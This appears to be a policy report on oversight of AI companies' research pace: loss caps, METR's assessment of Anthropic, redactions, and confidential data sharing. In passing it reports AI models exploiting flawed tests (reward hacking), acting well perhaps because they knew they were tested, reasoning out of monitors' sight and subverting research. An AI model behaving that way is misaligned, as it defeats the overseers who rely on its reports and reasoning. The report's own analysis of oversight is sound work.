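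Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 机器之心 gives the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own test) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
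| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's November internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is the stronger model.

Pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, partly because companies measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Measuring it again afterwards wouldn't help much. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what somebody else wrote, mistakes included, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for getting the answer right. A model can therefore become much better at proofs without getting better at predicting the next word of an ordinary document, and it may even get worse at that.

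*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised a similar problem with laws that assume larger pretraining runs are the route to more capable AI. It also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which the 2026 curves contradict. The problem remains, though, because a reader who has only the loss curve can't tell how well it tracks capability. Loss tracked capability fairly well in 2026, when pretraining was improving quickly, but very badly in 2024 and 2025, when most of the gains came later in training.

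### Raising the loss on purpose

A limit on how low a model's loss can go would give a company a reason to make its model look worse than it is, whereas the usual worry is that it will make the model look better. Kaplan thinks this would be easy and that the company would give up almost nothing by doing it, according to 机器之心. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, add a second training objective, or switch to a method that doesn't predict one token after another. It could also let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Any of these might raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model.

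Reported losses could drift upward without anyone intending to cheat, because a team choosing between two equally good training methods would have a reason to prefer the one with the higher loss. Customers never see the figure, so they wouldn't object. Companies would find it harder to depress a capability score, because they would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching that lie.

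In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could surely raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, but agreed that deliberately sabotaging performance on a known data set would be easy. If loss is only tracked, with no limit attached, a company that wants to impress investors would instead want a low loss, and could get one by training on text that resembles the test. Analysts should therefore trust the same loss curve less once a rule depends on it.

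### Where a limit would push the research

Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining alone to push companies towards riskier methods. They could put a smaller, cheaper base model through much heavier reinforcement learning, or move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the cap wouldn't apply. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train and might then advance faster once the limit lifted.

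Reinforcement learning is risky because a model learns whatever the scoring rewards. If a coding exercise has a flawed test, a model can learn to exploit the flaw, and heavy training strengthens that behavior. Anthropic runs thousands of coding exercises, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's evidence that stronger pretraining is safer comes from four models that went through the same batch of later training. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with larger and stronger base models behaved better, which fits the argument. But four models from one company are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so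 it may have behaved well because of the test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. A model that predicts better can do more reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. OpenAI found that as loss fell, its models could complete more tasks without a chain of thought, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan concedes these points but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, a forecast that the audit scores don't test.

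Kaplan's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and also tracks the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how much of the work still involves people. Outside evaluators would test unreleased models. These measures could work alongside Amodei's suggestion that a company wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research. The combination would have flagged o3, which a limit on loss alone would have missed. It would also bring back the harder problem of measuring AI's share of the research.

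### Collecting and checking the figure

Loss is very easy to collect, because nobody has to time skilled workers or grade essays. Companies already monitor it throughout pretraining, and scoring a finished base model on a fixed text takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Loss is also a leading indicator, available before a model goes through the rest of its training and is released.

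Pretraining loss is a better guide to capability than training compute, and the two companies largely agree on this. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases far less. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Publishing both loss and training compute for each model would be more useful than publishing either alone. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the gains due to better methods from those due to more chips.

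Publishing pretraining loss gives competitors useful information. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand", and Anthropic's curve revealed that three unreleased models existed and how strong they were. Competitors learn less when the test text and units are private, because they can't place their own models on the same scale. Scoring models on a shared text in bits per byte would make a common limit possible, but it would also show every competitor exactly how far ahead or behind it was.

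Outsiders can't check either curve. They would need the base model, which companies rarely release, and the test text, which in OpenAI's case is its own code. An assessor with access to both could rerun the calculation quickly. A better check would use the assessor's own text, written after the model's training ended so that it couldn't be in the training data. The assessor would also need training records to confirm that the company had handed over the final base model and not an earlier version, whose higher loss would understate the company's progress.

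## Independent assessors working inside companies

Most of a company's internal figures are as hard for outsiders to check as its loss curve. In a high-access assessment, a company gives outsiders its internal data and lets them interview its staff. METR published one on 5 November 2026 about the pace of research at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani reported that METR had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data" there.

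### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Fast progress helps a company attract investors, customers and researchers. When Anthropic announced in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as before, Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that the company had filed to go public days earlier. The announcement also included results from an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. The speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had run other tests that showed smaller gains.

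Companies can also benefit from understating their progress. A company that has promised extra precautions once research reaches a certain pace, or expects a law to apply at that pace, has a reason to report a figure just below it. Anthropic's safety policy sets such a threshold at twice the earlier pace. A company may also want to hide from rivals how well its methods work. An assessor who works from the raw records doesn't have to guess which of these pressures was stronger.

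### From agreement to publication

The company and the assessor first agree on the questions, the access, the payment and what the company may remove from the published report. METR asked whether the growth of Anthropic's internal capabilities had accelerated, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR took no money for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did accept free tokens for using Anthropic's models, and spent most of them analysing the data. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. Both are valuable to an organisation that tests AI models, so METR has something to lose if a company ends the relationship.

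The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, although Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR also held about fifteen interviews with staff, who could explain what the numbers meant. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

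METR alone chose the methods and drew the conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed information. If METR lacked this right, readers could not tell whether a report's main evidence had been removed.

### What METR saw

Anthropic gave METR measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of training compute, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's work and its forecasts for a future model, according to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic also shared headcount, staff surveys and data on how much its employees used AI.

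METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. It needed these dates to place unreleased models, which have no release date, on a chart of progress over time.

METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not rerun their benchmarks. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have given outsiders an independent view of compute allocation, one of the three things Anthropic had measured for itself in September.

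| Evidence | Did METR see it? | Could METR publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, including those of unreleased models | Yes | Yes |
| Key intermediate measures | Yes | No |
| Estimates of progress in algorithms | Yes | No |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Yes | No |
| Split of compute between capabilities and safety | No, Anthropic dropped the check | – |
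| The unreleased models themselves | No, METR did not ask | – |

### About twice the earlier pace

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two. METR also reported how much the estimate could change:

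| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Allowing for errors in each model's score (95% confidence interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Making other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Only a few recent models can do the hardest tasks, so there is little data on how much harder those tasks are than the rest. The harder they are, the more recent models have improved by solving them. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection therefore applies here, because the size of the acceleration depends on how the scale spaces its scores. The 95% interval doesn't account for this dependence, so it understates the uncertainty.

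METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores may have made the industry's earlier progress look faster than it was. The first explanation would be a reason to lower the estimate of 1.9, and the second would be a reason to keep it.

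The shape of the trend is also debatable. The unreleased models rule out a single jump with no lasting change of pace. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. That would mean slower future growth than METR's line implies, though both lines pass close to the same scores.

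Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The team relied partly on evidence the public can't see. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the conclusion.

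The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR is uncertain how far the gains carry over to messier work, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### What caused the speedup

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's records of training compute, so it could check whether that growth had sped up. Capability scores tend to rise by about the same number of points each time compute grows by the same factor. Compute that grows fourfold every year therefore raises scores at a steady rate, and it would have to grow faster to cause an acceleration.

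Redwood Research assumes that larger training runs account for a third of progress and better methods for the rest. On that assumption, if methods kept improving at the old rate, compute would have to contribute four times as much as before to double the overall pace. Training compute would have to grow 256-fold (4⁴) a year instead of fourfold, which anyone with access to the records would notice. However, METR's finding concerns only the compute used to train models. Extra compute for experiments could still have helped researchers find better methods sooner.

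METR guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher it interviewed said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

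In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, staff used emoji to vote on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra arrived at a similar number by working backwards from the doubled pace:

1. If training compute is growing no faster than before, better methods must account for the whole increase. They would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds of progress, and three times as fast if they supplied half. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
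2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the speed of discovery requires four times as much work, and tripling it requires nine times as much.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. This brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it looks, because both numbers are very uncertain and the polls were informal. Redwood's formula from March's survey results gives a different answer, that staff who did everything 12 times as fast would make AI progress about three times as fast, at the top of the range METR considered plausible. The staff may have overestimated their gains, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, or the extra work may be producing smaller returns.

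A rival explanation, which doesn't involve help from AI, is that Anthropic may just have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on Epoch's index in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each company sped up once, at a different time.

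This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it is harder to reconcile with the judgement that AI accounted for most of the speedup a year later. Future scores should help to decide between these explanations, because a single improvement in training methods should leave Anthropic at roughly its new pace, while AI that helps to build better AI could make the pace keep rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

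### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic told METR it had aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

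Anthropic's redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. METR could publish its chart of AECI scores, so outsiders such as dprkay can test whether another line fits. They can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing it. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for forecasts.

Assessments can be published without such heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies might escape control, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, no company had withheld anything important to the report's conclusions. Companies may find it easier to share evidence about safeguards than evidence about how they improve their models, which an assessment of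 pace has to examine.

A company with redaction rights could mislead readers by removing only the evidence that pointed one way, even if it left the assessor's conclusions intact. Mowshowitz thinks the published evidence makes a weaker case for acceleration than the evidence METR saw. If so, the redactions did not exaggerate Anthropic's progress, but a company might use the same right differently in the future. A second assessor with access to the unredacted evidence could check whether the redactions were one-sided. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full report.

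Some material may also become less sensitive with time. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in December, a month after METR's report. An access agreement could require the company to reconsider each redaction on a set date.

### Two versions of the August Risk Report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one. Anthropic's risk reports describe the dangers its models might pose and how it manages them. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

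In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

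The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it mattered because of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Readers of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, while readers of the private version would have learned that the company wasn't sure. According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

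METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was more definite than its private wording, and it erred in the direction that let the company avoid declaring a threshold crossed. This doesn't establish that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since it did believe its central estimate was probably too high.

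In the previous risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR reviewed the report and judged that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted the one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it.

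METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It recommended better surveys and more use of leading indicators.

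A careful reader of the February report could have spotted a weakness such as the small sample without special access. In August, only someone with both versions could have noticed the problem. METR compared them only as part of its wider assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to help oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz examined it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

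### Assessors who stay

An eleven-week visit covers one period, and the company knows when it will end. Amodei's September plan called for evaluators who would stay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The six team members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), written for a Japanese news site, reported that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team can.

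Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can require some redactions, which looks like a large exception after the November report.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Using several evaluators brings in different expertise and makes it harder for a company to favour one friendly assessor, but it also means more people see commercial secrets. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are especially important for measuring the pace of progress, because a new team could find a change that came only from its different methods.

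"Independent assessment" can mean anything from a short review of documents to permanent monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such claims comparable. At the first level, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that should still work if the company tries to deceive them. At higher levels, auditors need deeper access and rely less on what the company tells them.

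METR's autumn assessment examined Anthropic's data in depth, but it lasted a limited time and depended on records Anthropic supplied. It could not have ruled out a determined deception. Embedded evaluators would come closer to continuous verification, provided they can choose what to examine and trace a figure back to the original logs.

### Whether the assessors are independent enough

The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges believes the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks,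 but bank supervisors are backed by a government's legal powers.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR's findings appeared. METR has since contradicted Anthropic's public account of its pace, judged it plausible that the company had passed a threshold without declaring it, and told readers how much evidence was missing. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have done these things.

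The objection about authority has held up better. Anthropic invited METR, withdrew one planned check and decided what to redact. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Laws or binding agreements could take some of these decisions away from companies.

Assessors are also hard to find. They need to understand how companies train and test frontier models, and people who do can usually get jobs at those companies, as the job offer to METR's team member illustrates. Anthropic also requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which rules out many former employees. METR has worked with most of the leading American companies, so much of the public's independent evidence comes from one small organisation. A systematic flaw in METR's methods could affect its findings about every company.

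METR has measured the pace of research in this depth at only one company. Altman has supported giving evaluators employee-like access, but outsiders have no comparable estimate for OpenAI or Google. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or its rivals may have sped up earlier, as nostalgebraist's account of OpenAI suggests. An assessor could settle this by applying the same method at several companies, but each would have to trust the assessor not to reveal its confidential figures to the others.

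## Sharing confidential figures without exposing any one company

To compare companies, an assessor or government agency has to collect figures that the companies would not show each other, then publish something useful without revealing any one company's figures. The best way to do this depends on why the companies want to keep the figures private.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some figures are trade secrets, valuable because competitors don't have them. A company's compute allocation shows rivals how much it can afford and which kinds of research it is prioritizing. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers' goals could also reveal the company's strategy.

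Other figures would help attackers. A detailed permission list might show which systems an AI agent can change without review, so anyone who took control of the agent would know where to start. A company can fairly safely publish the overall share of simulated sabotage its safeguards catch, but a breakdown by type of attack would show which attacks get through.

Companies also worry about their reputation. Reports of AI subverting research could put customers off. Even good results can be awkward. If AI alone matches teams of people, the public may worry about unemployment or loss of control, and if teams of people and AI do much better than AI alone, the company's advertising for its agents looks exaggerated. Reputation is a poor reason for secrecy, because customers and regulators often need the embarrassing figures most. But it helps explain why nobody wants to publish first, since a company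 that counts its incidents looks worse than one that doesn't. Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem and suggest industry commitments or agreements that a government helps arrange.

Securities law affects companies that have sold shares to the public or plan to. In the United States, a listed company generally can't give important unpublished information to selected investors or analysts, but it can share it with people who have agreed to keep it confidential. It can therefore show an assessor its automation figures if the assessor keeps them private and doesn't trade on them. It can also publish the figures, but shareholders may sue if they are misleading, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer publishing fewer of them.

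Employees may object to time-tracking software, and Chan and colleagues warn that publishing salaries could also attract criticism or make relations between coworkers uncomfortable. For time use, they suggest reporting the mean and median across all researchers, which hides individuals in a large group. But they also want headcount broken down by team, and some teams are small. If the average salary for a team of three were published, anyone who knew two of the salaries could work out the third.

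A company can protect its staff by reporting separately only on groups above a minimum size, perhaps ten people, and by having an outside firm run its surveys so that managers never see individual answers. It can also delete screen records as soon as software has classified them. However, a ten-person minimum would prevent the company from reporting separately on a six-person safety team, which may be of particular interest to outsiders.

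### Which figures can be public

Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of all fourteen indicators and recommend reporting four of them confidentially to governments. They don't otherwise say exactly who should see what, so the last column below shows one way to apply their ratings.

| Sensitivity | Indicators | Who could see what |
|---|---|---|
| Low | AI's scores on research tasks; staff surveys on productivity | Each company publishes its results |
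| Low to moderate | Trials of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether safeguards catch sabotage; tests of models' tendency to misbehave; compute efficiency; researchers' use of time | Each company publishes summary figures and shows the breakdowns to assessors |
| Moderate | Capital share | Governments see each company's figure; the public sees an industry aggregate |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI-generated work; incidents of AI subverting research; researchers' numbers and performance; permission lists | Assessors and governments see the details; the public sees counts or short summaries |
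| High | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; compute allocation | Assessors and governments see each company's figures; the public sees only industry aggregates |

These ratings can change. Anthropic included compute allocation in its September figures, six months after Chan and colleagues had rated it highly sensitive. Reporting compute allocation in percentages rather than FLOP also reveals less, because percentages show how a company divides its compute but not how much it has.

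Industry aggregates only work for quantities that it makes sense to add or average, which excludes permission lists. A total of 40 subversion incidents across the industry might show that the problem is growing, but it wouldn't help a company look for the same behaviour in its own models. For that, its security staff would need to know what the AI did and how someone caught it.

An average can also hide the company that matters most. Suppose AI leads 10% of the research at four companies and 60% at a fifth. The simple average is an unremarkable 20%, even though one company may be close to automating most of its research. A government that receives the separate figures would notice this. It could tell the public that at least one company had passed 50% without naming it, but people in the industry might easily guess which one.

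### Why totals leak

Suppose companies A, B and C use 60,000, 35,000 and 5,000 chips to run AI agents for their own research, and a government agency publishes the total of 100,000. Company B subtracts its own 35,000 and learns that A and C use 65,000 between them. If B also knows that A is larger than B, A must use between 35,000 and 65,000 chips. If B knows that C is small, it will guess near the top of that range, which is only 8% above A's true figure.

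Statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to decide when a total is safe to publish. They withhold it if

$$T - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100} \times x_1$$

where *T* is the total, *x*₁ is the largest company's figure and *x*₂ is the second largest. The left side is what remains after subtracting the two largest, and it equals the amount by which B would overestimate A if it attributed everything else to A. The agency chooses *p*, the smallest percentage error it will accept. If *p* is 15, the remainder has to be at least 15% of 60,000, or 9,000. It is only 5,000, so the agency withholds the total. The rule concentrates on the second-largest company because it can subtract the most. Company C can only subtract 5,000, which leaves it with 95,000 chips to divide between A and B.

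Now suppose five companies have 50,000, 30,000, 12,000, 5,000 and 3,000 chips. The total is again 100,000. The second-largest company subtracts its own 30,000 and is left with 70,000, which is 40% more than the largest company has. The remainder, held by the three smallest companies, is 20,000. This is well above 15% of 50,000 (7,500), so the agency publishes the total.

That protection weakens if some of the companies publish their own figures, because rivals can subtract those too and better estimate the figures that remain confidential. If the company with 12,000 chips publishes its figure, the unknown remainder falls to 8,000, barely above the limit. If the company with 5,000 chips follows, only 3,000 remain and the agency should stop publishing the total.

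The p-percent rule assumes that B knows nothing about the smaller companies, which is unrealistic for AI. Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI reported the compute that Epoch AI estimated for them at the end of 2025 (1.74, 1.58 and 0.62 million H100-equivalents), and an agency published the total of 3.94 million. The remainder, 0.62 million, is more than 15% of OpenAI's figure, so the total passes the rule. But DeepMind could subtract its own compute and Epoch's 90% range for SpaceXAI, 0.55 to 0.70 million, from the total. It could then estimate OpenAI's compute at 1.66 to 1.81 million, a much narrower range than Epoch's own 1.25 to 2.19 million.

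A stricter version, the pq rule, accounts for such outside knowledge. The agency multiplies the remainder by the percentage error in rivals' existing estimates of it. SpaceXAI's range extends about 13% above the central estimate, and 13% of the 0.62 million remainder is about 0.08 million. That is less than 0.26 million, which is 15% of OpenAI's figure, so the agency would withhold the total. Adding Anthropic and Meta would probably allow the agency to publish the combined total, because Epoch's estimates for them are much less precise.

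Agencies also have to check whether anyone can recover a withheld figure from the rest of a table. If they publish the industry's total compute and every category except internal inference, readers can calculate the missing figure by subtraction. Agencies usually prevent this by withholding at least one other category.

### Delay, ranges and restricted access

An agency can delay publication until the figures are less useful to rivals, but by then they will also be less useful as a warning. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow by nearly 80% in three months. Delay may also protect companies less than it appears to. The US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), from a case about data sharing between meat companies, points out that data several months old can still be current if contracts last six months or a year. AI companies reserve hardware months ahead,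 so a company's compute allocation from last quarter may still reveal its current plans.

Ranges are quicker to publish. A company might report that internal inference takes 10–20% of its compute. Readers then can't see a rise from 11% to 19%, but a rise from 19% to 21% looks large because it moves the company into the next range.

Index numbers show growth without showing the level. If a company sets its first quarter's compute to 100 and reports 140 and 200 for the next two, readers learn that its compute has doubled but not how much it has. But anyone who learns one of the true values can calculate the others. If a stock market filing shows that the third quarter's compute cost $10 billion, the first must have cost $5 billion. Readers also can't use index numbers to compare the size of two companies, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves have the same drawback.

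A trusted intermediary can collect the raw figures, check that all the companies use the same definitions, and publish only totals. The companies have to agree on who the intermediary will be, and it needs funding that doesn't depend on their goodwill. Its database would also be very attractive to thieves. An intermediary is still probably the most practical choice for a new set of indicators, because someone has to notice when one company's figure suddenly triples and ask why.

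Restricted research rooms let approved outsiders analyse the detailed records without taking them away. Researchers work at a secure site or on a locked-down computer, and staff check each table before it leaves. Researchers can study much more interesting questions this way than they could with a published total, such as whether companies that use more internal inference also improve faster. But the process is slow, and others can't check the work unless they also get access. With so few companies, staff would have to block many tables.

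### Adding figures that nobody reveals

Secure computation lets companies calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone, including an intermediary. In a simple version, each pair of companies privately agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 412, B and C choose 87, and C and A choose 230. The companies' true figures, in thousands of chips, are again 60, 35 and 5:

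| Company | True figure | Random numbers | Figure it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | + 412 − 230 | 242 |
| B | 35 | − 412 + 87 | −290 |
| C | 5 | − 87 + 230 | 148 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Every random number is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel in the sum. Whoever adds up the three messages learns the total of 100 and nothing else. In practice the random numbers come from a very large range, so a message such as 242 reveals nothing about the company's figure.

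B can still subtract its own 35 from the total. Secure computation hides the figures while the companies add them up, but it doesn't limit what someone can work out from the result, so somebody still has to apply a test such as the p-percent rule. That is harder when nobody can see the separate figures. More complex methods can run the test on the hidden numbers, but they take longer to build and fewer people can check that they work.

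Mistakes are a bigger practical problem. If C types 5,000 because it thought the unit was chips rather than thousands of chips, the total will look absurd, but nobody can tell which company made the error. A deliberate lie of a plausible size would go unnoticed. Each company's own assessor could check its figure before it enters the calculation, so that no single organisation sees all the figures. The other companies also have to start again if one drops out halfway, because its random numbers no longer cancel.

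### Competition law and shared data

Competition law may stop companies from sharing figures even if all of them are willing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and these can include agreements to exchange information.

In the leading recent case, a firm called Agri Stats collected prices, costs and output from competing meat processors, audited the data and sold it back to them in detailed reports. It ranked the processors, updated some reports weekly and sometimes covered products that only two of them sold. According to the complaint, printed in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), processors worked out which anonymous figures belonged to which competitor. *Crying Fowl* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the government treated the exchange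 of information itself as the violation, not merely as evidence of a secret agreement on prices.

Sharing data can weaken competition without any such agreement. A company has little reason to cut its price if it expects rivals to see the cut and match it at once. The government's economist calculated that after Agri Stats suspended its reports, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. The case ended in a settlement, so no trial tested these estimates.

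The Justice Department considers an exchange of data between companies riskier when the data bears on prices, costs or output, and when it is detailed, recent and trusted by the companies. It warns that even averages and anonymous data can cause problems. Trust creates a dilemma for anyone tracking AI, because an independent auditor makes the figures more credible to the public but also more useful to companies that want to coordinate.

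Monitoring a slowdown creates the same difficulty. Members of a cartel need to know whether anyone is secretly producing more than agreed, so they can punish cheating. Companies that agreed to slow AI development would need similar checks on one another. Both groups could use the same data for very different purposes, so competition officials will reasonably want to know who receives it and what else the companies do with it.

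One antitrust precaution is to publish the aggregates. When the Justice Department announced the Agri Stats settlement in May 2026, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, called it a "significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for the broader market. AI companies that exchanged compute figures only among themselves would closely fit that description. A government survey with published totals would avoid this problem, and if the law required companies to answer it, they would not need an agreement with one another.

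The legal risk also depends on what the data describes. The law firm Pillsbury notes that US agencies have been much more relaxed about properly structured sharing of technical information on cyber threats. An account of how an AI agent evaded its monitors is more like that information than like a price list, so companies can probably share it with less legal risk than figures on how they allocate compute.

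### The US rules in 2026

For many years, companies could rely on a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which US agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of data. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, gives the conditions:

- A third party managed the collection.
- The data was more than three months old.
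- At least five companies contributed to each statistic, none supplied more than 25% of it, and nobody could identify any company's data.

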